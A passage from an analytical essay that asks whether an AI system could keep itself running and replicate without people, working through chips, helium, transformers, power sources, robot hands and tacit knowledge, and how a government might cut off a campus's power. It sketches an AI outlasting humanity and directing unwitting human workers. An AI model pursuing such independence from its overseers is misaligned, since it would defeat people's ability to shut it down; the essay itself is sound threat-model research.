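A workshop that could make everything except the chip package would therefore score over 99% by mass. It would produce very good heatsinks.

The extraction ratio also ranks difficulty in the wrong order. According to the NASA team's soil data, the copper in one A100 would take about 100 tons of lunar soil, while 70 grams would hold enough silicon, which is one of the most common elements in rock. But the silicon is harder to make into a working part, because it has to be purified and then printed with billions of tiny structures, and the ratio doesn't measure those steps.

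The count also leaves out materials that a factory uses up during production. Chip plants use helium for cooling, but the finished chip contains none, so *O*ₙ and *R*ₙ are both zero. The calculation would therefore give full closure to a chip plant that had no helium.

### Chips and the machines that print them

An analyst therefore has to go through the campus's critical parts by name. Research on AI supply chains helps only in part. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, partly to find chokepoints, where a few actors control the flow of something that others need. But they searched outwards from 36 developers of AI models, so their coverage is best near those developers. Their map also shows companies, so it helps an analyst work out who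 could cut off a supply, but it doesn't list the machines that a replacement supplier would need.

The first parts to consider are the accelerator chips. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes how a plant makes chips on a silicon disc called a wafer. The plant deposits a thin layer of material, coats it with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, etches away the unwanted material, and repeats the process for the next layer. A wafer can take up to six months to go through the hundreds of steps.

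The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines, which project the patterns. It is the only manufacturer of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers need for the smallest features on the most advanced chips. Its sales suggest that few places buy such equipment. In 2025, customers in China, Taiwan and South Korea accounted for about 80% of its revenue, and two customers accounted for 38%.

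ASML, in turn, buys all its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from one company, Carl Zeiss SMT. If Zeiss ended the relationship or couldn't produce optics for a long time, ASML says it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, and the summary page for its *2025 Annual Report* gives a total of 5,100 suppliers.

It is hard to find out how many parts one of these machines has. Engineers Ireland puts the EUV machine at Intel's plant in Leixlip at 100,000 parts, along with 3,000 cables and 40,000 bolts. *EUV complexity*, a picture caption from the trade site optics.org, gives more than 457,000 parts for a 17-tonne system from Trumpf, the company that supplies the lasers. That is much too light to be the whole machine, so the figure is probably for the laser alone. A component can't have more parts than the machine that contains it, so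 the two companies must have counted differently, with one treating as a single part what the other would count as several. Anyone who estimates *m* also has to decide what counts as one part, and could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

Chip plants also can't be scaled down to match a small customer's demand. At a 5% failure rate, the campus needs 3,300 new accelerators a year. If a wafer yields 30 working chips and the EUV machine has to print 20 layers on each wafer, ASML's current high-volume model, which prints 220 wafers an hour, would finish the year's work in about ten hours. The campus would still need the whole machine and everything required to build and repair it. The NASA team had the same problem with its chemical plant, which couldn't be much smaller than a ton and still work. Many of the 100-ton seed's subsystems were already close to the smallest practical size.

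An AI that inherited the world's chip plants would have an easier start. ASML reports that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If the AI could keep these machines working, it could have years to learn to build replacements. Until then it would still lack matter closure, because it would depend on machines it couldn't make.

### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

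Friedman's point about the tons of equipment behind a few ounces of chips has become stronger. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that ASML's first next-generation EUV machine weighed 150,000 kg and took 250 crates, 250 engineers and six months to install. The machine outweighs the NASA team's entire seed factory, whose designers tentatively allotted about 3 tons for making electronics. It is about 12 million times as heavy as the 13-gram package in an A100, far above the ratio of 35,000 to 1 that Freitas and Merkle gave.

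A ratio like this matters most when the equipment has to be launched into space. On Earth, weight is less of an obstacle, and a heavy machine can make up for it with speed. Freitas and Merkle calculated that at one chip a minute, their machine of several tons would produce its own weight in chips in 24 days, though it would not have produced a second machine. The machine's weight is a rough sign of how much other industry it needs, which the parts list measures directly.

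Freitas and Merkle used a robot arm designed by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler to show how molecular manufacturing (assembly atom by atom) would avoid the problem. The arm would have about four million atoms in some 50 parts, so it would be only about 50 times as heavy as one of its parts. Placing a million atoms a second, it could assemble its own mass in four seconds.

If such arms worked, the argument would be a good one, because the same kind of machine would make nearly every part, including its own, and the parts list would be very short. That is a better reason than weight. But the arm is still only a design, so microchips remain the leading vitamin part for AI systems.

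### What happened when the helium stopped

Chipmakers depend on a concentrated supply of helium, and part of it recently failed. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). The war with Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck Qatar's infrastructure. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) puts the loss at about 30% of the world's supply.

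Other producers kept more helium for themselves. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). China restricted its exports on July 10, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, took as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. The United States, which had sold its helium reserve in 2024, declared helium a critical material in October, and a senior energy official said that helium "could be a single point of failure".

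No other gas can easily replace it. The physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon might work but could cost 10,000 times as much.

Even so, the plants seem to have kept running. The chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any company shutting one down. Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted the company's allocation. SK Hynix of South Korea had said earlier in the year that it had enough stock and a range of suppliers. Customs data show that by July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

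A high concentration figure doesn't by itself mean that production will stop. Taiwan's chipmakers lost their main helium supplier and found another, because people on another continent were still running gas fields and willing to sell. A system that has to manage without people can't count on either. Helium mostly comes from natural gas processing, so a self-sufficient AI population would need gas wells and separation plants just to cool its wafers.

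### Quartz, transformers and coolant

Manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles before they draw it into the crystals that become wafers. Quartz consists of silicon and oxygen, which together make up more than 60% of lunar soil, so quartz would easily pass the element test. But impurities in the crucible can get into the silicon and spoil the wafers. The system therefore needs very pure quartz, which requires suitable deposits and a purification plant. Crucibles also wear out, so the system needs a steady supply of them.

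Transformers change the voltage of electricity between the grid and the servers. They are mostly steel, copper and insulation, and are far simpler than chips, but the campus still can't make one. A failed transformer can leave thousands of working accelerators without power. The campus comes closest to supplying itself with coolant. Where the coolant is mainly water, a campus with a well and a treatment plant could supply its own, though it would still need anti-corrosion chemicals and pump parts.

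The campus owns no mine, well or factory, so it fails on every item:

| Item | What the campus would have to add | When the gap would begin to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | A chip plant and its suppliers | When the surplus runs out, perhaps after decades |
| EUV lithography machines | Factories for optics, lasers and thousands of other components | When it tries to make the most advanced chips |
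| High-purity quartz | A mine and a purification plant | When it starts to grow silicon crystals |
| Helium | Gas wells and a separation plant | When it starts to run a chip plant |
| Transformers | Steel, copper and insulation works, and a workshop | When one fails and there is no spare |
| Coolant | A water source, a treatment plant and some chemicals | After a serious leak, or sooner if the system evaporates water |

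The campus can go longest without new supplies of the items that are hardest to make. An AI could have decades to work out how to make chips and still shut down in the first year because it lacks an electrical transformer. An analysis that covers only chips, as most discussions of AI hardware do, could miss the part that fails first.

### Easier hardware

To be independent, an AI wouldn't have to copy today's accelerators. It could choose chips that are easier to make, just as the lunar designers reduced their digging by choosing common elements. EUV machines print only the most intricate layers, and older deep ultraviolet machines still print most layers of most chips. Before EUV, manufacturers made fine features by exposing the same layer several times. ASML presents EUV as a way to avoid these repeated exposures, which need more masks (the master patterns) and more steps.

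Going back to the older method would remove the EUV machine and its special mirrors and lasers from the list. The AI would get slower chips that use more electricity for the same work, or would have to put up with more defects. It might accept that if it had no customers and could make its own software more efficient. But it would still need lithography machines, pure silicon, quartz, process gases and all the factories required to make them, so matter closure would be easier but still far beyond what a single campus could achieve.

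## Can the system power its own upkeep and construction?

A data center with its own power station can keep its chips running without the grid. But the chips and the power station will eventually wear out, and replacing them takes mines, smelters, chip plants and trucks, which also need energy. Energy closure means that the system can power all of this work. A system can power its chips, which is much easier, and still be far from energy closure.

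### Running chips and making them

Each accelerator on the campus, with its share of the server, draws 1.5 kilowatts. That is about 13 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, or 79 MWh over a six-year life. Suppose making a replacement takes 10 MWh, counting every step from mining the ore onwards. If 5% of the accelerators fail each year, making the 3,300 replacements would take 33,000 MWh a year, an average of just under 4 MW. Even if each replacement took three times as much energy, making the accelerators would still take far less energy than running them.

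Nobody can build an industry that small, because a chip plant has to keep its air clean and its temperature steady however few chips it makes. The plant and its suppliers might draw hundreds of megawatts to serve a campus that draws 100. They also need energy in other forms, such as fuel for mining trucks and heat for furnaces. Silicon smelters also use carbon as an ingredient, to remove the oxygen from quartz. Spare electricity on the campus would not meet any of these needs by itself.

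The lunar factory, by contrast, would use little of its power for computing. In the power budget in *Feasibility*, the central computer takes 37 kW of a nominal 1.7 MW, or about 2%. Chemical processing, which turns soil into usable materials, takes at least 80% of the total at either end of the team's range of estimates. Checking only that the computer had power would therefore have missed nearly all of the factory's power needs.

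### Six checks

An analyst can check a system's energy supply in this order:

1. Amount: does the system generate as much energy as it uses over a year?
2. Form and continuity: does the energy arrive as the right kind of electricity, heat or fuel, at the moment the system needs it?
3. Fuel: can the system get its own, and how long would its stocks last?
4. Operation: can the system run the power plant and respond when something goes wrong?
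5. Repair: can it fix the plant with the parts and tools it has?
6. Replacement: can it build new generators when the old ones wear out?

The analyst should go through the list of questions once for the chips and again for the industry that replaces them. The parts list for matter closure largely answers the question about replacement, because it includes generators along with all the other parts.

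Average power draw can be misleading even for the chips. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes AI sites whose draw of tens to hundreds of megawatts swings rapidly and widely because thousands of accelerators work in step. A generator that can easily supply the average might still trip when the accelerators all start or stop together. S&P Global lists smoothing these swings among the main uses of batteries at data centers. A campus disconnected from the grid has to absorb the swings with its own equipment.

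### The grid with nobody in charge

The campus's servers use 2,400 MWh a day. This figure and the estimates below exclude cooling, which would raise them all by a fifth if it needs 20 MW.

The grid can supply that amount in the right form, but other people do everything else on the list. The supply ends at once if the grid operator disconnects the campus, and if everyone has died, it lasts only as long as the grid can run unattended.

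Nobody has tested how long a large grid can run without human operators, and the rules are written on the assumption that nobody will need to know. British Columbia's version of the North American standard *Loss of Control Center Functionality* requires an operator that loses its main control center to have its backup fully working within two hours. This is a planning limit, and the grid wouldn't necessarily fail after two hours. Automatic equipment balances supply and demand from second to second, so a grid could keep running for some time if nothing went wrong.

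But power systems do fail. In February 2021, extreme cold knocked gas, coal and wind plants in Texas offline. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that operators narrowly avoided uncontrolled blackouts by quickly cutting off some customers. In August 2003, a blackout hit about 50 million people in Ontario and eight American states. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, lists among its causes overheated lines that sagged into trees, sensors and relays that nobody could repair quickly, and badly maintained control-room alarms. Human error also contributed, so an AI in the control room might have done better, but it would still have needed a way to cut back the trees.

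The fuel supply also depends on people. The Straight Dope, a popular question-and-answer column, asked experts how long the electricity would last in a zombie outbreak. They thought most gas pipelines would keep their pressure for only one to three days without people, while most hydroelectric plants in good order would run for days or weeks. These are informal guesses, but they fit the other evidence. An AI that relied on an unattended grid would probably have power for hours or days, and would be unlikely to have it for months.

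Backup generators would add a little time. If they produce 4 kilowatt-hours per litre of diesel, the campus would burn 600,000 litres a day. Tanks holding 1.2 million litres would last two days, after which 20 road tankers, each carrying 30,000 litres, would have to arrive every day. If the AI could manage on a tenth of its accelerators, using about 10 MW, the same tanks would last 20 days.

### On-site gas

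An efficient gas plant that uses its waste heat to drive a second turbine might convert 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. The campus would then need 4,000 MWh of gas a day, or about 380,000 cubic metres at 10.5 kWh per cubic metre. Simpler turbines and engines might convert 40%, in which case the campus would need 6,000 MWh a day, or about 570,000 cubic metres.

Plans to power data centers with plants like these grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. In March, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that data centers worldwide had 2 gigawatts (GW) of on-site gas power in operation and planned about 114 GW. In August, Fortune (2026) put the planned total at 126 GW. That month Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, counted 189 GW in development in the United States alone, including 16.9 GW under construction. Her count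 includes dedicated plants as well as those on the data center's side of the electricity meter, which may explain part of the difference.

Construction has since sped up. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, found that operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled between June and October. But developers may never build much of what they have announced. They had not named a turbine or engine manufacturer for more than half of the data center projects that Martos counted. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, expects on-site power to serve 22.5 GW of new American data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the additions. That would be a major change in how data centers get their power, but a much smaller one than the announcements suggest.

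Developers build on-site power plants mainly to get data centers running sooner. Connecting a data center to the grid can take as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that an on-site plant generally costs more than a grid connection but that developers will pay extra to start sooner. Some may use their plants only until they are connected to the grid.

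Generating its own power from pipeline gas doesn't bring a data center much closer to energy closure, because it would then depend on the gas company instead of the grid operator, and the gas company can shut off the supply. If everyone died, the gas would probably be the first thing to run out, within days if the experts' guess about pipelines is right. Some pipeline compressors run on grid electricity, so a blackout could cut off the gas even sooner.

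Replacing the generators is also hard. Martos reports that the three leading turbine manufacturers have waiting times of several years. Many data center developers have therefore turned to piston engines, which are quicker to make and install but burn more gas than the most efficient plants. An AI without suppliers is very unlikely to get a turbine, since even paying customers wait years while every factory is working.

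On-site power still affects how a government could shut the campus down. Calling the grid operator would no longer work, so the government would have to know who supplied the gas and whether the campus also had batteries, diesel or a second pipeline.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power needs no fuel. A solar array's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. At 25%, the campus would need 400 MW of panels to average 100 MW over the year. If the capacity factor falls to 15% in the darkest month, the campus would need about 670 MW to maintain that average.

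The system also needs batteries. If the panels produce nothing for 14 hours on a winter night, the servers use 1,400 MWh before morning. If five cloudy days cut the 400 MW array to a fifth of its average output, it would generate 480 MWh a day against a need for 2,400 MWh. The batteries would have to supply the missing 1,920 MWh each day, or 9,600 MWh in all, which is nearly seven times the storage needed for one night.

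The 400 MW array could not then recharge the batteries, because the servers use everything it generates on an average day. Doubling the array to 800 MW would reduce the five-day shortfall to 7,200 MWh and leave a surplus of 2,400 MWh on each average day afterwards. The batteries would be full again in three such days, or slightly longer because they lose some energy.

An AI could avoid most of this expense by slowing down. Running a tenth of its accelerators would take only 240 MWh a day, half of what the original array produces in dull weather, and 140 MWh of storage to get through the night. Most customers would not accept a 90% cut in service whenever it was cloudy, but an AI with no customers left could operate this way.

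A solar-powered AI system would probably lack repairs before anything else. Inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses, break down, and batteries lose capacity with age. But a large array has many inverters, so it loses power gradually, whereas a campus with one big turbine can lose all its power at once. If 10% of the working inverters failed each year and nothing repaired them, about a tenth would still work after 22 years. By then the batteries might be useless, and the AI might have to stop every night.

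The critics of AI Impacts therefore make a fairly strong case about operating power with their example of a scavenging AI and its solar panel, but they show much less about energy closure. If panels last 30 years and batteries 15, maintaining the 400 MW array and a 1,400 MWh battery takes about 13 MW of new panels and 93 MWh of new batteries every year. The campus would need a panel factory, a battery factory, the mines and refineries that supply them, and enough power to run them all.

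### Nuclear power

A reactor goes much longer between fuel deliveries than a gas plant. Operators typically refuel reactors every 18 to 24 months, according to the US Energy Information Administration. A small reactor of about 100 MW on a similar schedule could outlast any likely stock of diesel.

A nuclear reactor needs constant human attention, at least under American law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) quotes a rule that a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The rules for new commercial plants allow for designs that rely less on people in an accident. Even for these, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires enough licensed staff to monitor the reactor continually, as well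 as people for maintenance, chemistry, firefighting and security. Another section, *Facility licensee requirements*, lets an automated system stop the plant from following unsafe changes in demand, but it requires a licensed person to directly supervise the loading of fuel unless the reactor can refuel while running.

These rules reflect what regulators will accept, which may be much less than what machines can do, and an AI wouldn't need a licence if there were no regulators left. The operating record is better evidence of how much attention reactors need. The NRC's status report for 20 October 2025 lists one reactor held at 47% power because of its chemistry and another reduced to 85% to keep the grid stable.

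American reactors also had 55 unplanned outages in 2023, according to the EIA, or about 0.6 per reactor across roughly 93 reactors. If outages occur at random, a reactor has about a 40% chance of running for 18 months without one. Those reactors were fully staffed, and an unattended one would presumably do worse. The longest unplanned outage of 2024, at Waterford in Louisiana, lasted 59 days after two transformers caught fire. A campus that depended on one reactor and couldn't replace a transformer might never recover from such a fire, however much uranium it had left.

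| Power source | What 100 MW requires | First human-supplied thing to run out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2,400 MWh a day | Supervision of the grid and its fuel supply | Probably hours or days; at once if the operator disconnects the campus |
| Backup diesel | 600,000 litres a day | Diesel | Two days on 1.2 million litres |
| On-site gas | 380,000–570,000 cubic metres a day | Pipeline gas | Perhaps one to three days |
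| Solar and batteries | At least 400 MW of panels and 1,400 MWh of storage, and much more for dull winters | Repairs and spare parts | Probably years, with gradual losses |
| Nuclear | A small reactor | Operators and repair crews | At the first fault the system can't clear; fuel lasts 18–24 months |

### A roof that grows with the factory

The lunar designers planned for energy closure from the start. One of their two designs was a large factory that might need gigawatts. They chose solar power for it because a nuclear plant would be too heavy and "difficult to replicate in any case". Each factory would make the solar equipment that its copies needed, along with its regular products.

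The 100-ton seed factory was smaller but followed the same principle. Robots would put up a small temporary array, then build a canopy of solar cells over the whole site and extend it as the factory grew. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, an appendix to the NASA report, assumes 150 watts of usable power per square metre. At that rate, 1.7 MW requires about 11,300 square metres, which is a circle with a radius of 60 metres, the same radius the team gave the factory.

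The canopy that powers the factory weighs 22 tons, or 22% of the factory's mass. If every kilogram takes the same energy to make, the factory would use 22% of each working year's energy, about 80 days' worth, to make the canopy for its copy. On these figures, the factory has enough power to reproduce its own power supply, which no data center campus can do.

The result depends heavily on the 1.7 MW figure. The team's estimates for the seed's subsystems add up to between 0.47 and 11.5 MW. At 11.5 MW, a canopy of the same design would be nearly seven times as large and weigh about 150 tons, more than the entire seed. A factory that made 100 tons of equipment a year could not finish even the canopy for its first copy on time.

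The team also listed ways to store power through the two weeks of lunar darkness but didn't explore them in depth. The basic design goes on standby during that time, so one working year takes two calendar years. An AI could similarly slow down in cloudy weather, since a system can often manage with less storage if it takes longer to do its work.

A data center in a suitable orbit could get almost constant sunlight on its solar panels, so it would need no fuel and very little energy storage. But if nothing visited it to repair or replace its parts, it would run only until they failed and could never build another data center. It would therefore lack energy closure despite its reliable supply of operating power.

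## Can the work be directed and done without people?

A campus can have a spare transformer in its yard and still lose power because nobody connects it. Control closure covers noticing that the old transformer has failed, deciding to replace it, knowing the safe order for disconnecting the cables, and doing the lifting and bolting.

### Decisions, handling and know-how

An analyst should check three abilities separately for each task:

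- Decisions: can the system notice what needs doing, plan the work, and change the plan when something goes wrong?
- Handling: can it do the physical work with robots or other machines that it controls?
- Know-how: does it know the settings, tricks and warning signs that make the work succeed?

The NASA team's original requirements divide the work differently, with command under information closure and the manipulation of matter under matter closure. In their checklist, the team also separated whether the system can repair its subsystems from whether its computers can control them. A computer may be able to order a repair that the system lacks the means to carry out.

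A single score for control would hide gaps in the abilities each task requires. Suppose the campus depends on 100 regular tasks. The AI can make the decisions for 90 of them, has the know-how for 60 and can do the handling for 20. The average is 57%, but the system can do at most 20 tasks because each requires all three abilities. If it lacks the know-how for the 20 tasks its robots can handle, it can do none. In that case, better decision-making would raise the average but not the number of tasks it can do.

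Running a replicating factory involves several kinds of decisions. Georg von Tiesenhausen, one of the four members of the lunar replication team, later worked out how such a factory might manage itself. His *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982) describes an autonomous system that compares signals from the factory with a model of how it should be running and corrects any difference. An external system sorts events in the surroundings into a limited number of standard situations, each with a stored response. It ignores signals below a set threshold so that many minor events don't overwhelm it.

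He included an intelligent system to handle situations that nobody had programmed for, but made it optional because he expected most factories to work without it. Today's AI agents are strongest at the reasoning he treated as optional. He also listed how much people would intervene, and at what points, among the questions that still needed work.

### From missing direction to missing hands

NASA's lunar designers imagined a factory in which the computer on the Moon would only relay commands from human operators on Earth to the robots. In a compromise version, the computer would handle routine work while people supervised. If engineers could not automate a process, the team expected them either to redesign it or to keep people in the system permanently as "symbionts".

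An AI system may be able to direct work that it cannot do. An agent on the campus might diagnose a failing pump, find the right replacement and write out the repair procedure, yet have no way to make the repair. People would then do it by following the agent's instructions.

How people could stop the system depends on whether it needs them to direct the work or to do it. A factory run from Earth depends on a radio link, and its operators can stop sending commands. An AI that can't do physical work itself depends on workers in many places, who would have to stop working, and some of them might not know that they were working for it.

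The lunar team, however, called assembly by robot "a difficult task at present" and noted that manufacturers still built robot arms by hand. The arms were also weak for their weight. The team estimated that even getting a robot to copy itself from finished parts would take about five years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars. If the robot could not do the assembly, the engineers would redesign the robot until a similar one could.

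### What computer viruses prove

Freitas and Merkle offered computer viruses as proof that complete information closure is possible, since tens of thousands of kinds had spread across the internet, copying themselves with nobody directing them. They also pointed out that the instructions for a self-replicating system can be short, often less than a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

The argument is sound if the thing replicating is a file. Copying a file takes only a few operations, and a computer virus can direct all of them, so an artificial system can direct its own copying.

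But viruses achieve only control closure. People build, power and repair every computer that a virus runs on. A virus can have short instructions because the computer it infects already has a processor, an operating system and a network connection. In this respect it is much like the robot that only has to insert a fuse. The description of the lunar seed factory ran to 272 billion bits, more than 250,000 times as long as the virus's instructions.

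Even on control, a computer virus passes only if the system's boundary excludes the computer, which leaves out nearly everything that is hard to control. If the system includes the computer, the virus would have to direct a chip plant to make another computer, and no virus can do that.

Freitas and Merkle's two existence proofs therefore don't show that a single system can achieve matter, energy and control closure together. American factories show that matter and energy closure are possible when people direct the work. Computer viruses show that software can direct its own copying, but people supply everything else. An AI agent that copies its weights onto another server wouldn't achieve all three either, although it could do a lot of damage, as viruses have.

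### How well AI agents run long projects

The decision check has the best evidence, because researchers can test it without building anything. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly as freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the brief and files the professional had, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

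In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had succeeded on 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 20.8%.

This is very fast progress on projects that are hard to specify and take a skilled person a day or more. But the index leaves out much of what running a campus involves. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labour, projects that require interaction with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. They also made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job, whereas a campus manager has to work without knowing, for example, which pump will fail next.

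The score is also hard to convert into a chance of keeping the campus running. If a repair plan depended on five such projects in a row, each with an independent 41.3% chance of success, the plan would succeed only about 1% of the time. But if the AI could recognise a failed attempt and try again with the same chance of success, it would complete a given project within four attempts about 88% of the time. That estimate is optimistic, because an agent that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail for the same reason every time. Still, the AI's ability to check its own work may matter more than its success rate on the first attempt.

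Mazeika and colleagues used human evaluators because they judged that automated systems couldn't yet assess such complicated work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 tests its work as it goes, can run loosely defined engineering projects for days, and can coordinate more than a thousand subagents (copies of itself or other models that it directs). This coordination would be useful for managing a campus, but the campus would need it for years.

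In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence said that agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Cotra thought this helped explain why they did worse on open-ended projects, and gave the example that a leading model could not yet run a vending machine profitably. The Remote Labor Index doesn't show whether agents have since caught up, because it tests each project separately. An agent could score well on it and still cause a flood on the campus because it forgot why it had bypassed a valve six months earlier.

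### Robot hands

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is the robots' brains, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. Lee puts more emphasis on their bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them, and he thinks current robots are nowhere near matching them.

Collier raised a related argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she understood it, engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they have no data for teaching robots the same manual skills. The usual reply is that robots can use different senses. Self-driving cars, for example, use radar and laser ranging to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

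Recent evidence on robot control software favours Cotra's view. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics benchmark, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But a simulated hand doesn't wear out, and a simulation can only include forces that its designers know how to model.

Real robot hands are improving too. People's Daily's *Getting a grip* (2026) describes a contest in Beijing in August where the winning pair picked up a screwdriver and fastened 18 screws in under five minutes, or about 17 seconds per screw. That would be fast enough for much of the repair work on the campus, where even a robot ten times slower would often be useful. But the robot would also have to find the screws, which may be behind a bundle of cables.

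Soft materials are harder to handle. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that separating two pieces of fabric is hard because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it. Data centers are full of cables and hoses, which also bend.

*Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that competition among Chinese suppliers is lowering prices, but that developers still have to prove that hands with several fingers can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Much of the recent growth in humanoid shipments has come from theme parks, shops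 and other public venues, according to *The global humanoid robot index* (HumanoidMegaHub). Work in such places is weak evidence that a robot could rebuild a cooling pump.

### Who repairs the robots?

Lee also objects that robots need too much maintenance. He imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, so its owner has to send the robot back to the factory. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself.

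Robot breakdowns are a problem of cost for a company, but for an AI without people the limit is how much robot labour repairs take. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If each repair takes 20 hours of robot work, including making the parts, repairs use a fifth of the robots' labour. If each repair takes 100 hours, repairs use all of it. A system could therefore tolerate robots that break down too often for any business to buy, as long as repairing them took little robot labour.

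But cost still matters before the people are gone, because it affects how many robots companies install.

Lee also suggested that if robots were cheap and reliable, people could make up for the robots' poor hands by redesigning machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. The lunar team similarly planned to redesign a robot until another robot could assemble it. A campus could be built with servers that slide out whole and pipes that connect with a single push. But the power stations, mines and chip plants would need similar changes, and most of their equipment is designed for human hands.

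### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left all the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to get the chip plants running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent which fault. This is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people haven't written down and may not be able to explain.

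The survivors in Lee's story have the other two abilities, with billions of workers and plenty of people who can manage a project, but they still can't make chips because they lack the know-how. An AI with excellent robots could have the same problem.

Cotra gives two answers. AI companies might train their systems on the engineers' tacit knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Alternatively, AIs might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

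The strength of the profit motive depends on what limits chip production. Lee doubted that replacing the workers would make an existing plant run much faster. Cotra replied that the main gain would be building more plants, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but wondered whether the shortage was of expertise that is hard to write down, which robots would not supply. Collier pointed out that the incentive may be weaker further up the supply chain. For example, a company might spend heavily to automate a chip plant without paying to automate the small factory that makes one of its valves.

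Trial and error would also be slow. A wafer can take six months to pass through a plant, so an AI that learned only from finished chips would get about two rounds of results a year. It could learn faster by testing many variations at once and measuring wafers between steps. An AI with a large surplus of accelerators might have decades to learn chipmaking, but it would need to understand electrical transformers and cooling much sooner.

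Automation inside the plants can make this problem harder to see. Lee expects that most routine tasks in chip plants are already automated and that people stay mainly because machines sometimes need fixing. Similarly, data center software can move work away from a failed server, but a technician usually has to replace the broken part. A plant might automate 99% of its working hours and still stop at the first fault that falls in the remaining 1%. The share of work automated is therefore a poor measure of how long a plant could run without people. A better test would be to have everyone leave and measure how long the plant keeps running.

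### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself if everyone died, might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's caution comes from machines he has reported on. Six years before he spoke with Cotra, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected them to spread quickly. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they didn't seem to need any major hardware breakthrough. Self-driving cars followed a similar path. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly, but it proved very hard to predict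 how long it would take to handle the rest.

Cotra expects robotics to develop more like language models than like delivery robots or self-driving cars, which each do only one job. Programmers first automated narrow skills, such as arithmetic and chess, one at a time. Models trained on a broad range of text then learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. If physical skills follow this pattern, general-purpose robots could take over many jobs at once, including obscure ones that nobody would have automated individually.

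The main question is probably whether one kind of robot can learn most of the jobs in the supply chain. If it can, the number of jobs matters much less. Lee's estimate is reasonable if every job needs its own machine and its own years of debugging, because the supply chain contains an enormous number of jobs.

Cotra also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which highly intelligent AIs might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks it could require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He compares the human body to a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

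Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would look for better robot hands, rising production and robots taking over more of the AI supply chain. She would expect the humanoid route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would look at the number of humanoid robots, their capabilities, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still filling gaps that specialised machines could not.

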